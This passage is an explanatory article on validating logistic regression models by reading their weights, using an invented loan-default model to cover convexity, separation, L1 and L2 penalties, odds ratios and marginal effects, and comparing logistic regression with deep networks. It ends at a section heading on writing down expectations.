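# Validating a logistic regression by reading its weights, and when to prefer it to a deep network

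## How logistic regression works and why its fit is reproducible

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome with two possible values, such as whether a borrower defaults or repays. It multiplies each input by a number, adds the products together and converts the total into a probability. The statistician Joseph Berkson developed and popularised the method from 1944, and it has been the most common model for such outcomes since about 1970. Hospitals use it to estimate how likely an injured patient is to die. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

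A fitted logistic regression is interpretable because it has one weight per input. The person validating it can often print the entire model on one page and compare each weight with what lenders or doctors already know. A deep network passes its inputs through several layers of learned nonlinear transformations, and its individual weights rarely have a meaning that can be checked this way. Networks can be more accurate, so anyone choosing between the two has to know how useful the readable weights are. That depends first on how software computes them.

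### The model and its parts

A feature is one input to the model, such as the number of payments a borrower has missed. A weight, which statisticians call a coefficient, is the fitted number that multiplies a feature. The intercept is a fitted number added to the sum of the weighted features. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate weights with a model that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, in which the word "awesome" should have a high positive weight and "abysmal" a very negative one.

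The intercept plus the weighted features gives a score, z, which can be any number at all. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Linderman (2025), in *Lecture 2*, of a Stanford course in applied statistics, starts from this mismatch: a plain weighted sum, read directly as a probability, will sometimes come out below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression therefore treats z as the log-odds of the outcome, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Solving for p gives the sigmoid function:

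p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 to 0.88 and log-odds of −2 to 0.12.

An invented loan model will serve as the running example from here on. It has three features and predicts whether a borrower will default:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt as a percentage of income − 0.1 × years in job

A borrower with 2 missed payments, debt at 40% of income and 5 years in the same job has log-odds of −3 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.33. Missed payments and debt have positive weights, so they raise the predicted risk, while time in a job has a negative weight and lowers it. Raising e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the feature rises by one unit.

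### The loss and its gradient

To fit the model, software looks for the weights that agree best with past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. It measures disagreement with the cross-entropy loss. Write y = 1 for a borrower who defaulted and y = 0 for one who repaid. The loss on one loan is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

which is just −ln p for a defaulter and −ln(1 − p) for everyone else. If the borrower above defaults, the loss is −ln 0.33, or 1.10. If the borrower repays, it is 0.40. Confident errors cost far more: a prediction of 0.01 for someone who then defaults has a loss of 4.6. Adding up the losses over all past loans gives the quantity that the software minimises, and the weights at the minimum are also the ones that make the observed outcomes most probable. Statisticians call them the maximum likelihood estimate.

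No formula delivers these weights directly, so the software has to search, and the gradient directs the search. Substituting the sigmoid into the loss and simplifying leaves

ln(1 + e^z) − yz

The derivative of this loss with respect to z is p − y, the prediction minus the outcome. A one-unit change in weight j changes z by xⱼ, the value of the feature it multiplies, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is (p − y)xⱼ. The gradient over the whole dataset is the sum of (p − y)x across borrowers, where x is the list of a borrower's features with a constant 1 in front for the intercept.

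Suppose all the weights start at zero and the first loan in the data belongs to our borrower, who defaulted. The model predicts 0.5, so p − y is −0.5 and the gradient is −0.5 for the intercept, −1 for missed payments, −20 for debt and −2.5 for years in job. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, so here every weight increases. The debt component is twenty times the missed-payments component only because debt is measured in percentage points. Practitioners therefore usually standardise the features before fitting, to give each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

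Every component of the gradient is zero at the minimum. The intercept's component is zero when the predicted probabilities add up to the number of defaults. If 80 of 1,000 training loans defaulted, the 1,000 predictions sum to 80. A validator who has the training data can check this with one line of code. A mismatch means that the search stopped early, the software penalised the intercept, or the weights were fitted to different data.

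### Why the loss is convex

A convex loss is one on which every local minimum is a global minimum. Whether a loss has this property depends on its curvature, which a second round of differentiation supplies. The probability p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), so the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where the sum runs over the loans and x xᵀ is the table of products of each feature with every other. Now pick any direction v in which to change the weights. The curvature of the loss in that direction is

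vᵀHv = Σ p(1 − p)(v·x)²

Each term is a positive number times a square, so the total can't be negative. The loss is therefore convex, meaning that it curves upwards or runs straight in every direction at every setting of the weights. *The Math of Training and Interpreting Logistic Regression Models* (2023) reaches the same result without the Hessian: ln(1 + e^z) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a standard convex function, and subtracting the linear term yz leaves it convex.

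Every local minimum of a convex loss function is also a global minimum, as lecture notes from Middlebury College show. Suppose A is a local minimum and another point B has a lower loss. Because the function is convex, the loss along the straight line from A to B lies on or below the chord joining the two values, and this chord slopes down from A. Points arbitrarily close to A therefore have a lower loss than A, which contradicts the assumption that A is a local minimum.

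### When the best weights are unique

A convex loss can still reach its lowest value at many different settings of the weights. This can happen only if the curvature is zero in some direction v. At finite weights p(1 − p) is always above zero, so by the curvature formula, the curvature in direction v is zero only if v·x is zero for every loan. That means some feature is an exact linear combination of the others, counting the constant as a feature. If no feature is, the loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum.

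The weights are no longer unique if the loan model includes "months in job" alongside "years in job". Months are always 12 times years, so any pair of weights in which the weight on years plus 12 times the weight on months equals −0.1 gives identical predictions and fits the data equally well. The weights on years and months could be −0.1 and 0, or they could be 1.1 and −0.1, which makes years in a job look like a risk factor. The same mistake is harder to notice when analysts include one indicator for renters and another for owners in data where everyone is one or the other. The two indicators always add up to 1, which duplicates the constant term.

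When features are exactly collinear, a loss that is strictly convex in the score is not strictly convex in the weights. The Middlebury College notes derive the second property from the first without covering this case. A validator should therefore confirm that the feature matrix has full rank, which standard software reports, before reading any weight as a fact about the data. If features are strongly but not exactly correlated, the minimum is still unique, but the loss can be nearly flat around it.

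### When the best weights are finite

The loss can keep falling as the weights grow, so that no finite weights minimize it. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) uses an example from a textbook by Alan Agresti. One feature takes the values 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The outcome is 0 for the four lowest values and 1 for the four highest, so a cut at 50 separates the classes perfectly. By symmetry, the best intercept is −50 times the weight, so only the weight is left to choose. The table gives the total loss for several weights, with and without an L2 penalty (explained in the next part) of half the squared weight.

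| Weight | Total loss | Loss plus penalty | Predicted probability at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.014 | 1.019 | 0.73 |
| 0.39 | 0.041 | 0.117 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.139 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.99995 |
| 2 | 0.000000004 | 2.000 | 0.999999998 |

Without the penalty, a larger weight always gives a lower loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weight is best. With the penalty, the minimum is at about 0.39.

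Software will still report weights for separable data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to that number. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the weights, so their reported size depends mostly on when the software stopped. The ratios between the weights do converge, to those of the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, but very slowly, and a different optimiser can converge to different ratios.

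*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates a theorem by Albert and Anderson that a finite estimate exists if and only if the classes overlap, meaning that every possible weighted sum puts at least one observation on the wrong side. Under complete separation, some weighted sum puts every observation on the right side, and the estimate is infinite. Under quasi-complete separation, which is easier to overlook, some weighted sum puts no observation on the wrong side but leaves some exactly on the boundary, and the estimate is again infinite. Suppose seven borrowers in the loan data have a past bankruptcy and all seven defaulted. The weight on bankruptcy then grows without limit, even if the other borrowers overlap and the other weights look ordinary.

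Small samples make separation a practical problem. In 10,000 simulated datasets with no true effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of cases with 49 observations, 3.4% with 98 and none with 490. Adding features also makes separation more likely. For normally distributed features unrelated to the outcome, Candès and Sur put the threshold for separation at one feature for every two observations when the classes are balanced. The threshold drops to about one feature for every four observations when 90% of outcomes fall in one class, and features that do predict the outcome lower it further. These thresholds are for large samples, and rare yes-or-no features can cause separation well below them.

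A linear program, a routine optimisation that takes seconds on data of ordinary size, can show whether any separating sum exists. Separation also affects the reported standard errors. As the predictions approach 0 and 1, p(1 − p) approaches zero and so does the Hessian, which makes the standard errors very large. A weight of 25 with a standard error of 4,000 is a sign of separation and shouldn't be read as a strong effect.

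### How L1 and L2 penalties work

A penalty is a term added to the loss to shrink the weights. An L2 penalty adds γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where the analyst sets the strength γ. It adds γ times each weight to the gradient, so it pulls large weights toward zero more strongly than small ones. It also adds γ to the Hessian in every penalised direction. The penalised loss then has no flat directions, so its minimum is unique even when the model includes the same duration in both months and years. The penalty also keeps the weights finite on separable data, because it grows without limit as the weights grow, while the unpenalised loss can't fall below zero.

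An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. It pulls a weight of 0.01 toward zero as strongly as a weight of 10, so a feature whose effect on the loss is too small to overcome that pull gets a weight of exactly zero, which makes the model shorter. L1 also keeps the weights finite, but it doesn't guarantee that they are unique. If two columns of the data are identical, an L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between them, whereas under L1 every split of that weight with matching signs has the same penalty.

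How the penalty is applied affects what the weights mean. The penalty depends on the units of each input. If debt is recorded as a fraction instead of a percentage, its weight must be 100 times as large to give the same predictions, and the penalty rises accordingly. This is another reason to standardise first. Jamieson (2018), in lecture slides from the University of Washington, warns against penalising the intercept. In the loan model, shrinking the −3 towards zero would push predictions up towards 50% for reasons unrelated to the borrowers.

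Linderman says the usual way to set γ is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on observations held out of the fitting. A penalised weight is smaller by design than the unpenalised one, so a validator needs to know the type and strength of the penalty before comparing a weight with a published figure.

### A reproducible fit and a readable model

People who trust a model because "it is only a logistic regression" often treat two separate properties as one reason. Lipton calls them algorithmic transparency, which concerns what one can prove about the training procedure, and decomposability, which means that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation.

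Because the loss in logistic regression is convex, every sound optimiser run to convergence arrives at the same weights from any starting point, provided the minimum is unique and finite. This makes the fit reproducible. In *Reproducibility in Optimization*, Ahn, Jain and colleagues (2022) define reproducibility as getting the same or largely similar results from the same code on the same data, and distinguish it from replicability, where the data change. Without a penalty, logistic regression may not have a unique, finite minimum on a new dataset, since the classes may be separable or the features collinear. Lipton's claim that training a linear model will provably converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets, is therefore too strong for unpenalised logistic regression.

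Actual software also stops slightly short of the minimum. Ahn and colleagues proved that small numerical errors can lead two runs to different near-optimal solutions even on a convex loss, and that more computation narrows the gap. The gap is minor for models small enough to validate by reading their weights. With an L2 penalty of strength γ, a solution whose penalised loss is within ε of the minimum has weights within √(2ε/γ) of the best ones. If γ is 0.01 and ε is one ten-billionth, the distance is at most 0.00014. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian as well as the gradient, typically reaches this precision in a few iterations. A second analyst with the same data, features and penalty should therefore match the reported weights to several decimals, and a failure to do so needs an explanation. A match doesn't show how far the weights would move if the data changed, which requires refitting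 to measure.

A logistic regression is readable because its score is a sum over named features. The convexity proof doesn't depend on those names. The University of Edinburgh's *Logistic Regression* notes point out that any transformation of the inputs can replace x, and the proof still holds. For example, a kernel classifier scores a new borrower by similarity to each past borrower and fits one weight per past borrower, so a lender with 5,000 old loans gets 5,000 weights. With a convex loss and an L2 penalty, the fitted classifier is reproducible, but nobody can check it against what lenders know about debt or missed payments because no weight corresponds to either.

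A model can also be easy to read without having a reproducible fit. Suppose we kept the three loan features but chose the weights that misclassify the fewest past loans. The model would be as easy to read as the original, but two analysts could get different weights that are both optimal. According to the Middlebury College notes, this loss almost never has a unique minimiser, because small changes to the weights usually leave the number of errors unchanged, and no efficient algorithm can find a minimiser in general unless P = NP.

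A logistic regression can have readable weights and a reproducible fit and still be wrong. If default risk falls during the first years in a job and rises again near retirement, a loan model with only one weight for years in job will fit a straight line to that curve. If a clerk recorded late payers as defaulters, the weights will describe late payment. Refitting the model on the same data will reproduce either error.

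### What changes in a deep network

Suppose the lender replaces the loan model with a small network that has one hidden layer of 50 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the three features and passes it through a nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the 50 results. The network has 251 fitted numbers, compared with four in the logistic regression.

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer of a neural network, along with all the weights going in and out of them, leaves every output unchanged. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, surveys such symmetries. A layer of fifty units can be ordered in 50! ways, about 3 × 10^64, so each function the network can compute normally has at least that many settings of the weights. With several hidden layers the counts multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes. Networks built from ReLU units,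 which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, also have a continuous family of equivalents. Scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor doesn't change the function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes. According to notes on neural networks from the University of Edinburgh, the values of individual parameters are often completely arbitrary and have no interpretation in isolation.

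The reorderings also show that the loss can't be convex unless one hidden unit is enough for the task. On a convex loss, the average of several minima is also a minimum. But averaging the 50! reorderings of a best network gives 50 identical hidden units, which together can do no more than a single unit. Hidden units that start with equal weights also receive equal updates and stay equal, so Jurafsky and Martin start networks from small random values, while they start logistic regression from zero.

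Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its outputs, but networks trained from different random starts also end up computing different functions. *FlowGenesis* (2026) compared networks that adjust their own size, trained on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) in runs that differed only in the random seed. Even after the hidden units were matched as well as possible, the similarity of the weights was only 0.41 to 0.45, where 1 is identical, and pairs of networks gave the same answer on 90.3% to 91.5% of images. Some of this disagreement is related to the networks' modest accuracy, and networks with a fixed architecture might be more consistent. When a logistic regression has a unique, finite minimum, any two converged runs have the same weights and make the same predictions.

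Networks trained from different random seeds can have similar accuracy but differ much more in other respects. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of one image network varied by only half a percentage point across 50 seeds. The paper itself examined certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the prediction. Across ten seeds, the gap between the best and worst network reached 83%. Fixing the seed removes much of the variation between runs, though Ahn and colleagues note that rounding differences on modern graphics processors can still lead to significantly different models. Fixing the seed also gives developers no reason to prefer the resulting network to one from another seed.

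## Turning weights into statements about odds and probabilities

Each weight in the loan model is the change in the log-odds of default when a feature increases by one unit, and few lenders think in log-odds. A validator first has to find out the features' units and how the analyst coded them. The validator can then use the weights to calculate a particular borrower's odds of default and convert those odds into a probability.

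### Units and standardised weights

The raw weights in the loan model are 0.8 for missed payments, 0.03 for debt and −0.1 for years in job. Ranking the features by these weights understates the importance of debt, because a unit of debt is one percentage point of income and borrowers differ by far more than that. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 missed payment, 20 percentage points of debt and 8 years in a job. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives standardised weights of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. By this measure, years in job matters as much as missed payments, and debt matters three-quarters as much.

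If the analyst standardises the features before fitting, the software reports these standardised weights directly. The intercept becomes the log-odds of default for a borrower with average values. If the averages are 0.5 missed payments, debt at 30% of income and 7 years in a job, the new intercept is −2.4, a probability of 0.083. A validator has to know whether the reported weights are standardised. Someone who reads the 0.6 for debt as a weight per percentage point will think that each extra point raises the odds of default by 82%, when it raises them by 3%. The deployed system also has to keep using the means and standard deviations from the training data. If it recalculates them for each batch of applicants, a borrower's score will depend on the other applicants in the batch.

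A standardised weight depends on how much the feature varies in the population as well as on the model. At another lender, where years in job has a standard deviation of 4, the same raw weight of −0.1 gives a standardised weight of −0.4, although each year still has the same effect on the log-odds. Raw weights are therefore better for comparing lenders.

Standardising is also less helpful for yes-or-no features. Suppose the lender adds an indicator for a previous default, and its weight is 1.5. A borrower with a previous default then has 4.5 times the odds of an otherwise identical borrower without one. But because only 2% of borrowers have a previous default, the indicator's standard deviation is only 0.14, and its standardised weight is 0.21, about a third of the figure for debt.

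Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, keep the two values of a yes-or-no input 1 apart and scale the other inputs to a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight on a scaled input is then the change in log-odds when that input rises by two standard deviations, roughly the distance from a low value to a high one. On this scale the loan weights are 1.6, 1.2 and −1.6, which can be compared with the indicator's weight of 1.5. A change of 5 in log-odds moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.50, or from 0.50 to 0.99, and Gelman and colleagues consider it unlikely that a typical change in one input would do that much.

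### Reference categories and missing values

A feature with several categories needs an indicator for every category except one, the reference. Suppose the lender records whether borrowers rent, have a mortgage or own their home outright. With renters as the reference, the weights might be −0.3 for a mortgage and −0.5 for owning outright. If outright owners are the reference instead, the same model has weights of 0.5 for renting and 0.2 for a mortgage, and its intercept is lower by 0.5. The predictions are identical, but the mortgage weight has changed sign, so readers need to know the reference group to interpret it. If the reference group is very small, all the weights for the feature are uncertain, because each one measures a difference from a group with little data.

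With a penalty, the choice of reference changes the predictions as well, because pulling each weight towards zero pulls each category towards the reference. An analyst who uses an L2 penalty can avoid this by keeping all three indicators as 0s and 1s. The penalty makes the solution unique. If the intercept is unpenalised, the three weights add up to zero, so each one measures how far its category is from the average of the three categories.

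Missing values need their own code. In the classical missing-indicator method, the analyst fills each gap with a constant, often zero or the mean, and adds an indicator that is 1 wherever the value was missing. The indicator's weight depends on that constant. If the lender fills missing debt with the mean of 30% and the indicator gets a weight of 0.4, a borrower with missing debt has log-odds 0.4 higher than an otherwise identical borrower with debt at 30%. If the lender fills with zero instead, the indicator's weight has to be 1.3 to give the same predictions, because it must also include the 0.9 that debt at 30% contributed. A validator who sees only the 1.3 might think failing to report debt is a serious warning sign.

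According to *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022), which analyses linear models, adding the indicators doesn't change the best predictions if values go missing completely at random. If a value's absence helps predict the outcome, the indicators let the model use that information. But good predictions don't make the other weights trustworthy. *Missing Data and Prediction* (2017) cites earlier findings that the simple fill-in version biases the estimated weights even when values go missing completely at random. In the loan model, for example, debt and missed payments rise together. When a borrower's debt is missing, the constant can't reflect the real amount, so the weight on missed payments absorbs part of debt's effect.

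### Why a penalty needs a shared scale

Unless the features share a scale, a penalty shrinks some weights more than others. An L2 penalty on the raw loan weights is the sum of 0.64, 0.0009 and 0.01, and 98% of it comes from missed payments. Shrinking that weight can reduce the penalty substantially, while shrinking the weight on debt barely changes it. After standardisation, missed payments and years in job each account for 39% of the penalty, and debt accounts for 22%.

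Standardising is one of several common ways to scale features, and the choice can decide which features stay in the model. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted linear regressions with an L1 penalty to four real datasets, once with the features scaled by their standard deviations and once by their largest absolute values. On one dataset, the five largest weights under the first scaling were all exactly zero under the second.

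Rare yes-or-no features suffer most. For a linear regression with uncorrelated features and no noise, Larsson and Wallin's formulas imply that an L2 penalty of strength λ on an unscaled feature multiplies its weight by

nv / (nv + λ)

where n is the number of observations and v is the variance of the feature. Take n = 1,000 and λ = 100. An indicator that applies to half the borrowers has a variance of 0.25 and keeps 71% of its weight. An indicator that applies to 2% of them has a variance of 0.0196 and keeps 16%. Scaling both by their standard deviations removes the difference, and each then keeps 91%.

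The same scaling doesn't work for an L1 penalty. With standardised features and the same n and λ, a true weight of 1 shrinks to 0.8 for the common indicator and to 0.29 for the rare one. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the two weights equal, but Larsson and Wallin show that it also makes the estimates noisier. They also found that no scaling of this kind removes the difference when a model combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so the analyst has to set a separate penalty strength for each feature.

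In a penalised logistic regression, each loan counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. Few loans have a rare feature, so there is little data to offset the penalty on its weight. A weight near zero is therefore weak evidence that a rare feature is harmless. The validator can refit the model with a much smaller penalty on that feature and see whether the weight grows.

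### Odds ratios

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The applicant from the first worked example, who has 2 missed payments, has a default probability of 0.33 and therefore odds of about 0.5, or one default for every two repayments. Each extra unit of a feature multiplies these odds by that feature's odds ratio, which is 2.23 for a missed payment, 1.03 for a percentage point of debt and 0.90 for a year in the job.

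Odds ratios multiply, so an extra 20 points of debt multiplies the odds by about 1.03 twenty times. Using the unrounded ratio, that comes to 1.82, whereas adding 3% twenty times would give only 1.6. Ratios below 1 are also easy to underrate. The odds ratio of 0.45 for eight more years in a job looks like a smaller effect than the 2.23 for one missed payment, but the two cancel exactly.

The odds ratio for a feature is the same for every borrower, although it can change if the analyst adds another feature to the model. The ratio of the probabilities depends on the borrower's starting probability. The table shows the effect of one more missed payment at five levels of risk.

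| Probability before | Probability after | Change | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | +0.012 | 2.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.198 | +0.098 | 1.98 |
| 0.33 | 0.525 | +0.193 | 1.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.690 | +0.190 | 1.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.952 | +0.052 | 1.06 |

The odds ratio is 2.23 in every row. Saying that a missed payment "more than doubles the risk" is accurate for the borrower whose risk starts at 0.01, but wrong for our applicant, whose risk rises from 0.33 to 0.525. A report that gives an odds ratio should therefore use the word "odds" or give the two probabilities.

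### Changes in probability

For a small change in a feature with weight w, the probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p)w per unit. The factor p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which it reaches at p = 0.5, so dividing the weight by 4 gives the maximum rate. Getting Genetics Done's *Using the "Divide by 4 Rule" to Interpret Logistic Regression Coefficients* (2010) derives this shortcut, which appears in a textbook by Gelman and Hill. *The Divide by 4 Rule* applies it to a model with a weight of 0.16 on a car's miles per gallon, so one more mile per gallon changes the predicted probability by at most 4 percentage points.

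The w/4 limit also holds when the input changes by a whole unit, because the curve is never steeper than w/4. For missed payments, the limit is 0.20. The exact maximum change for one unit is tanh(w/4), which here is 0.197 and occurs when a borrower's probability goes from 0.40 to 0.60. The rule is useless for large weights, because a weight of 8 gives a limit of 2 and no probability can change by more than 1.

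The limit is also far too high for low-risk borrowers, who make up most of a typical loan book. A borrower with average features has a default probability of 0.083, and one more missed payment raises it to 0.168. That increase of 0.085 is less than half the limit. To get the actual figure, a validator should run the model on the borrower's features with and without the change and subtract one probability from the other.

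Doing this for several borrowers also shows that features interact on the probability scale even when the model has no interaction term. One more missed payment adds 0.193 to our applicant's risk, but 0.120 (from 0.130 to 0.250) for an applicant with the same history and no debt. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the weight on an interaction term in a logistic regression measures interaction on the odds-ratio scale, which is different from interaction in the probability itself.

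### Average marginal effects

Many practitioners find the weights of a logistic regression hard to interpret, according to *Linear Model and Extensions*, which offers the average marginal effect as another measure. For a continuous feature in a model like this one, it is the weight times the average of p(1 − p) over the borrowers in the data:

average marginal effect = w × (1/n) Σ p(1 − p)

For three borrowers with default probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.33, p(1 − p) is 0.020, 0.090 and 0.222, which averages 0.110. Multiplying that average by the weight for missed payments, 0.8, gives an average marginal effect of 0.088. The individual effects are 0.016, 0.072 and 0.177, so the average doesn't closely match any of them. For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst sets the feature to 1 and then to 0 for every borrower and averages the differences in predicted probability. The same approach suits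 counts such as missed payments, which can't change by a fraction.

The average of p(1 − p) is the same for every continuous feature, so ranking these features by average marginal effect gives the same order as ranking them by raw weight, with the same dependence on units. The average marginal effect also depends on which applicants are in the data. If the lender starts accepting riskier applicants, the average marginal effect of debt will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

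*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) describes two alternatives. One is to calculate the effect for a borrower with average features, which gives 0.061 for missed payments here. The other is to calculate it for feature values the analyst chooses by hand. The second suits validation well because a credit officer can name a few kinds of borrower the lender sees and judge whether the effect is reasonable for each.

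### Contributions to one prediction

When a borrower asks why their risk is high, the lender can split the score into one part per feature, each equal to the feature's weight times its value. For our applicant, the parts are 1.6 for missed payments, 1.2 for debt and −0.5 for years in job. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) proves that changing one feature changes the log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. The lender can therefore report each part as a separate risk score.

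The contributions depend on the baseline. The figures above compare the applicant with someone who has no missed payments, no debt and no time in their job, and few real borrowers fit that description. Compared with the average borrower, the contributions are 1.2 for missed payments, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for years in job, added to a baseline of −2.4. Debt goes from a major reason to a minor one, and years in job changes sign because the applicant's 5 years are fewer than the average of 7. Both splits are correct, but an explanation sent to a borrower should include the baseline used.

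Contributions add up only in log-odds. In probability, a feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features change. Suppose a lender starts from the average borrower's probability of 0.083 and wants to know how much of the increase comes from missed payments. They add 0.148 if they change first, but 0.202 if they change after debt and years in job. Any chart that divides a probability among the features therefore needs a rule for handling order, such as averaging over the possible orders, and the validator should ask which rule was used.

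An exact split can also misrepresent risk. *Additive Logistic Models* notes that if two features interact and the model has no term for the interaction, their separate contributions can absorb its effect and become misleading. If missed payments matter mainly for borrowers with high debt, the loan model will still assign the same contribution per missed payment to every borrower.

### Can practitioners read the weights?

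The conversions above take several steps, and people who have only the weights may get them wrong. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested this with fellow employees of the bank JP Morgan in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* The paper opens with two invented customers, Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks are 0.10 and 0.25. The model labels anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both customers learn that one feature has a weight of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, and want to know what one more unit of it would do.

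One more unit multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's odds go from 0.111 to 0.556, a probability of 0.357, so she stays low-risk. Bob's odds go from 0.333 to 1.667, a probability of 0.625, so he becomes high-risk. They received the same explanation, and neither could have known the outcome without doing the arithmetic.

Dervovic and colleagues propose to replace the sigmoid with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1:

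p = 1/2 + z / 5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1

*Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) introduced the linearised additive model. The analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression, then replaces the sigmoid with a function made of three straight pieces, without retraining. Dividing each weight by 5.2, a number chosen to minimise the squared difference between this function and the sigmoid, gives the change in probability per unit of the feature. This change is the same for everyone whose prediction stays between 0 and 1. One unit of Alice and Bob's feature adds 0.31 to the probability. In the loan model, one missed payment adds 0.154 and one point of debt adds 0.006.

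The researchers invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the firm to take a survey. Of these, 46 replied, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the questions. Each question showed two models, a logistic regression and its linearised version, each with an intercept and two weights. The participants didn't know what kinds of models they were looking at. Three training examples showed how the outputs changed as an input rose or fell. In six test questions, the participants saw an input change and had to say, for each model, whether the output would rise or fall and by how much. The options for the size were about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "I don't know". The researchers suggested relying on intuition but allowed calculators.

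Most answers about direction were correct for both models, as expected, since the sign of a weight gives the direction in either. The linearised version did slightly better, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% interval). Questions about size were much harder. For the logistic regressions, the most common answer was "I don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few were correct. For the linearised models, most answers were correct, and the success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% interval). One participant found the logistic regression easier to use, 13 preferred the linearised model, and the largest group chose neither.

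The design somewhat favoured the linearised models. Their answer takes one multiplication, while the logistic answer requires the sigmoid, which nobody had told the participants about. The answer options also favoured the linearised models. In the first two test questions, the linearised output changes by 0.20, which was one of the options. The logistic output changes by 0.126, so a participant with a good estimate still had to choose between 0.1 and 0.2. The gap would probably be smaller among people who know the formula and have time to use it, as anyone validating a model should. The survey is closer to real conditions for customers or managers who receive a list of weights without the formula.

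### What the linearised model costs

Dervovic and colleagues measured how much linearising reduced performance on 24 datasets about credit and bankruptcy. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random defaulter above a random repayer, where 0.5 is chance. Linearising lowered the AUC by 0.003 for each of two more elaborate models, which apply logistic regression to features cut into ranges. For logistic regression on unprocessed features, the estimated drop was 0.000. That figure is weak evidence, because 13 of the datasets came from the lending platform Lending Club, and on these the model's AUC was only 0.50 to 0.68, which left little accuracy to lose. We should still expect a small drop in general, because with a single sigmoid the straight line keeps borrowers in the same order, and the AUC can change only where the cut-off turns different predictions into ties.

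Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, worsened more. The researchers sorted predictions into 15 ranges and compared the average prediction in each range with the share of positive outcomes. Linearising increased the average gap by about 0.005 and the largest gap by about 0.03. They describe these increases as small, but the average gap was already around 0.2 for the more elaborate models on most of the datasets, so the results are weak evidence of what linearising would do to a well-calibrated model.

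The cut-off is a bigger problem for lenders. Any prediction below about 7% becomes 0 and any above about 93% becomes 1. The table shows the effect on the loan model.

| Borrower | Logistic regression | Linearised model |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, debt 10%, 5 years in job | 0.039 | 0 |
| Average borrower | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Our applicant | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Our applicant with one more missed payment | 0.525 | 0.519 |
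| Our applicant with 7 missed payments in total | 0.964 | 1 |

The two models nearly agree for mid-range probabilities. At the low end, the linearised model predicts 0 for both a borrower with a 1% chance of default and one with a 6% chance, but a lender that sets interest rates by risk needs to distinguish them. On the Lending Club data, one of the linearised models rounded between 81% and 94% of its predictions to 0 or 1. A prediction of exactly 0 for someone who then defaults has an infinite cross-entropy loss. Dervovic and colleagues suggest limiting predictions to a range slightly inside 0 and 1, or using a flatter line, which fits the sigmoid less closely. They advise against the method where differences such as that between 97% and 99.99% matter.

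A lender can avoid these drawbacks by keeping the logistic regression and printing its predictions for a set of typical borrowers next to the weights. The survey didn't test this approach, or odds ratios or marginal effects with an explanation attached. All the participants were volunteers from one firm. The models had two features called X1 and X2, so participants couldn't draw on knowledge of lending, and real models with twenty features would be harder to work through in one's head. The participants also had to predict outputs, which is a different task from noticing that a model is faulty. The study included no deep network, so it didn't measure how much easier a logistic regression is to read.

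## Checking the weights against what is already known

A credit officer who sees a negative weight on missed payments in a default model will suspect a mistake before running any test. The validator uses the same kind of knowledge to check the weight on every feature. The validator should write down what to expect before seeing the weights, because it is easy to find a plausible reason for almost any sign afterwards.

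### Writing down expectations

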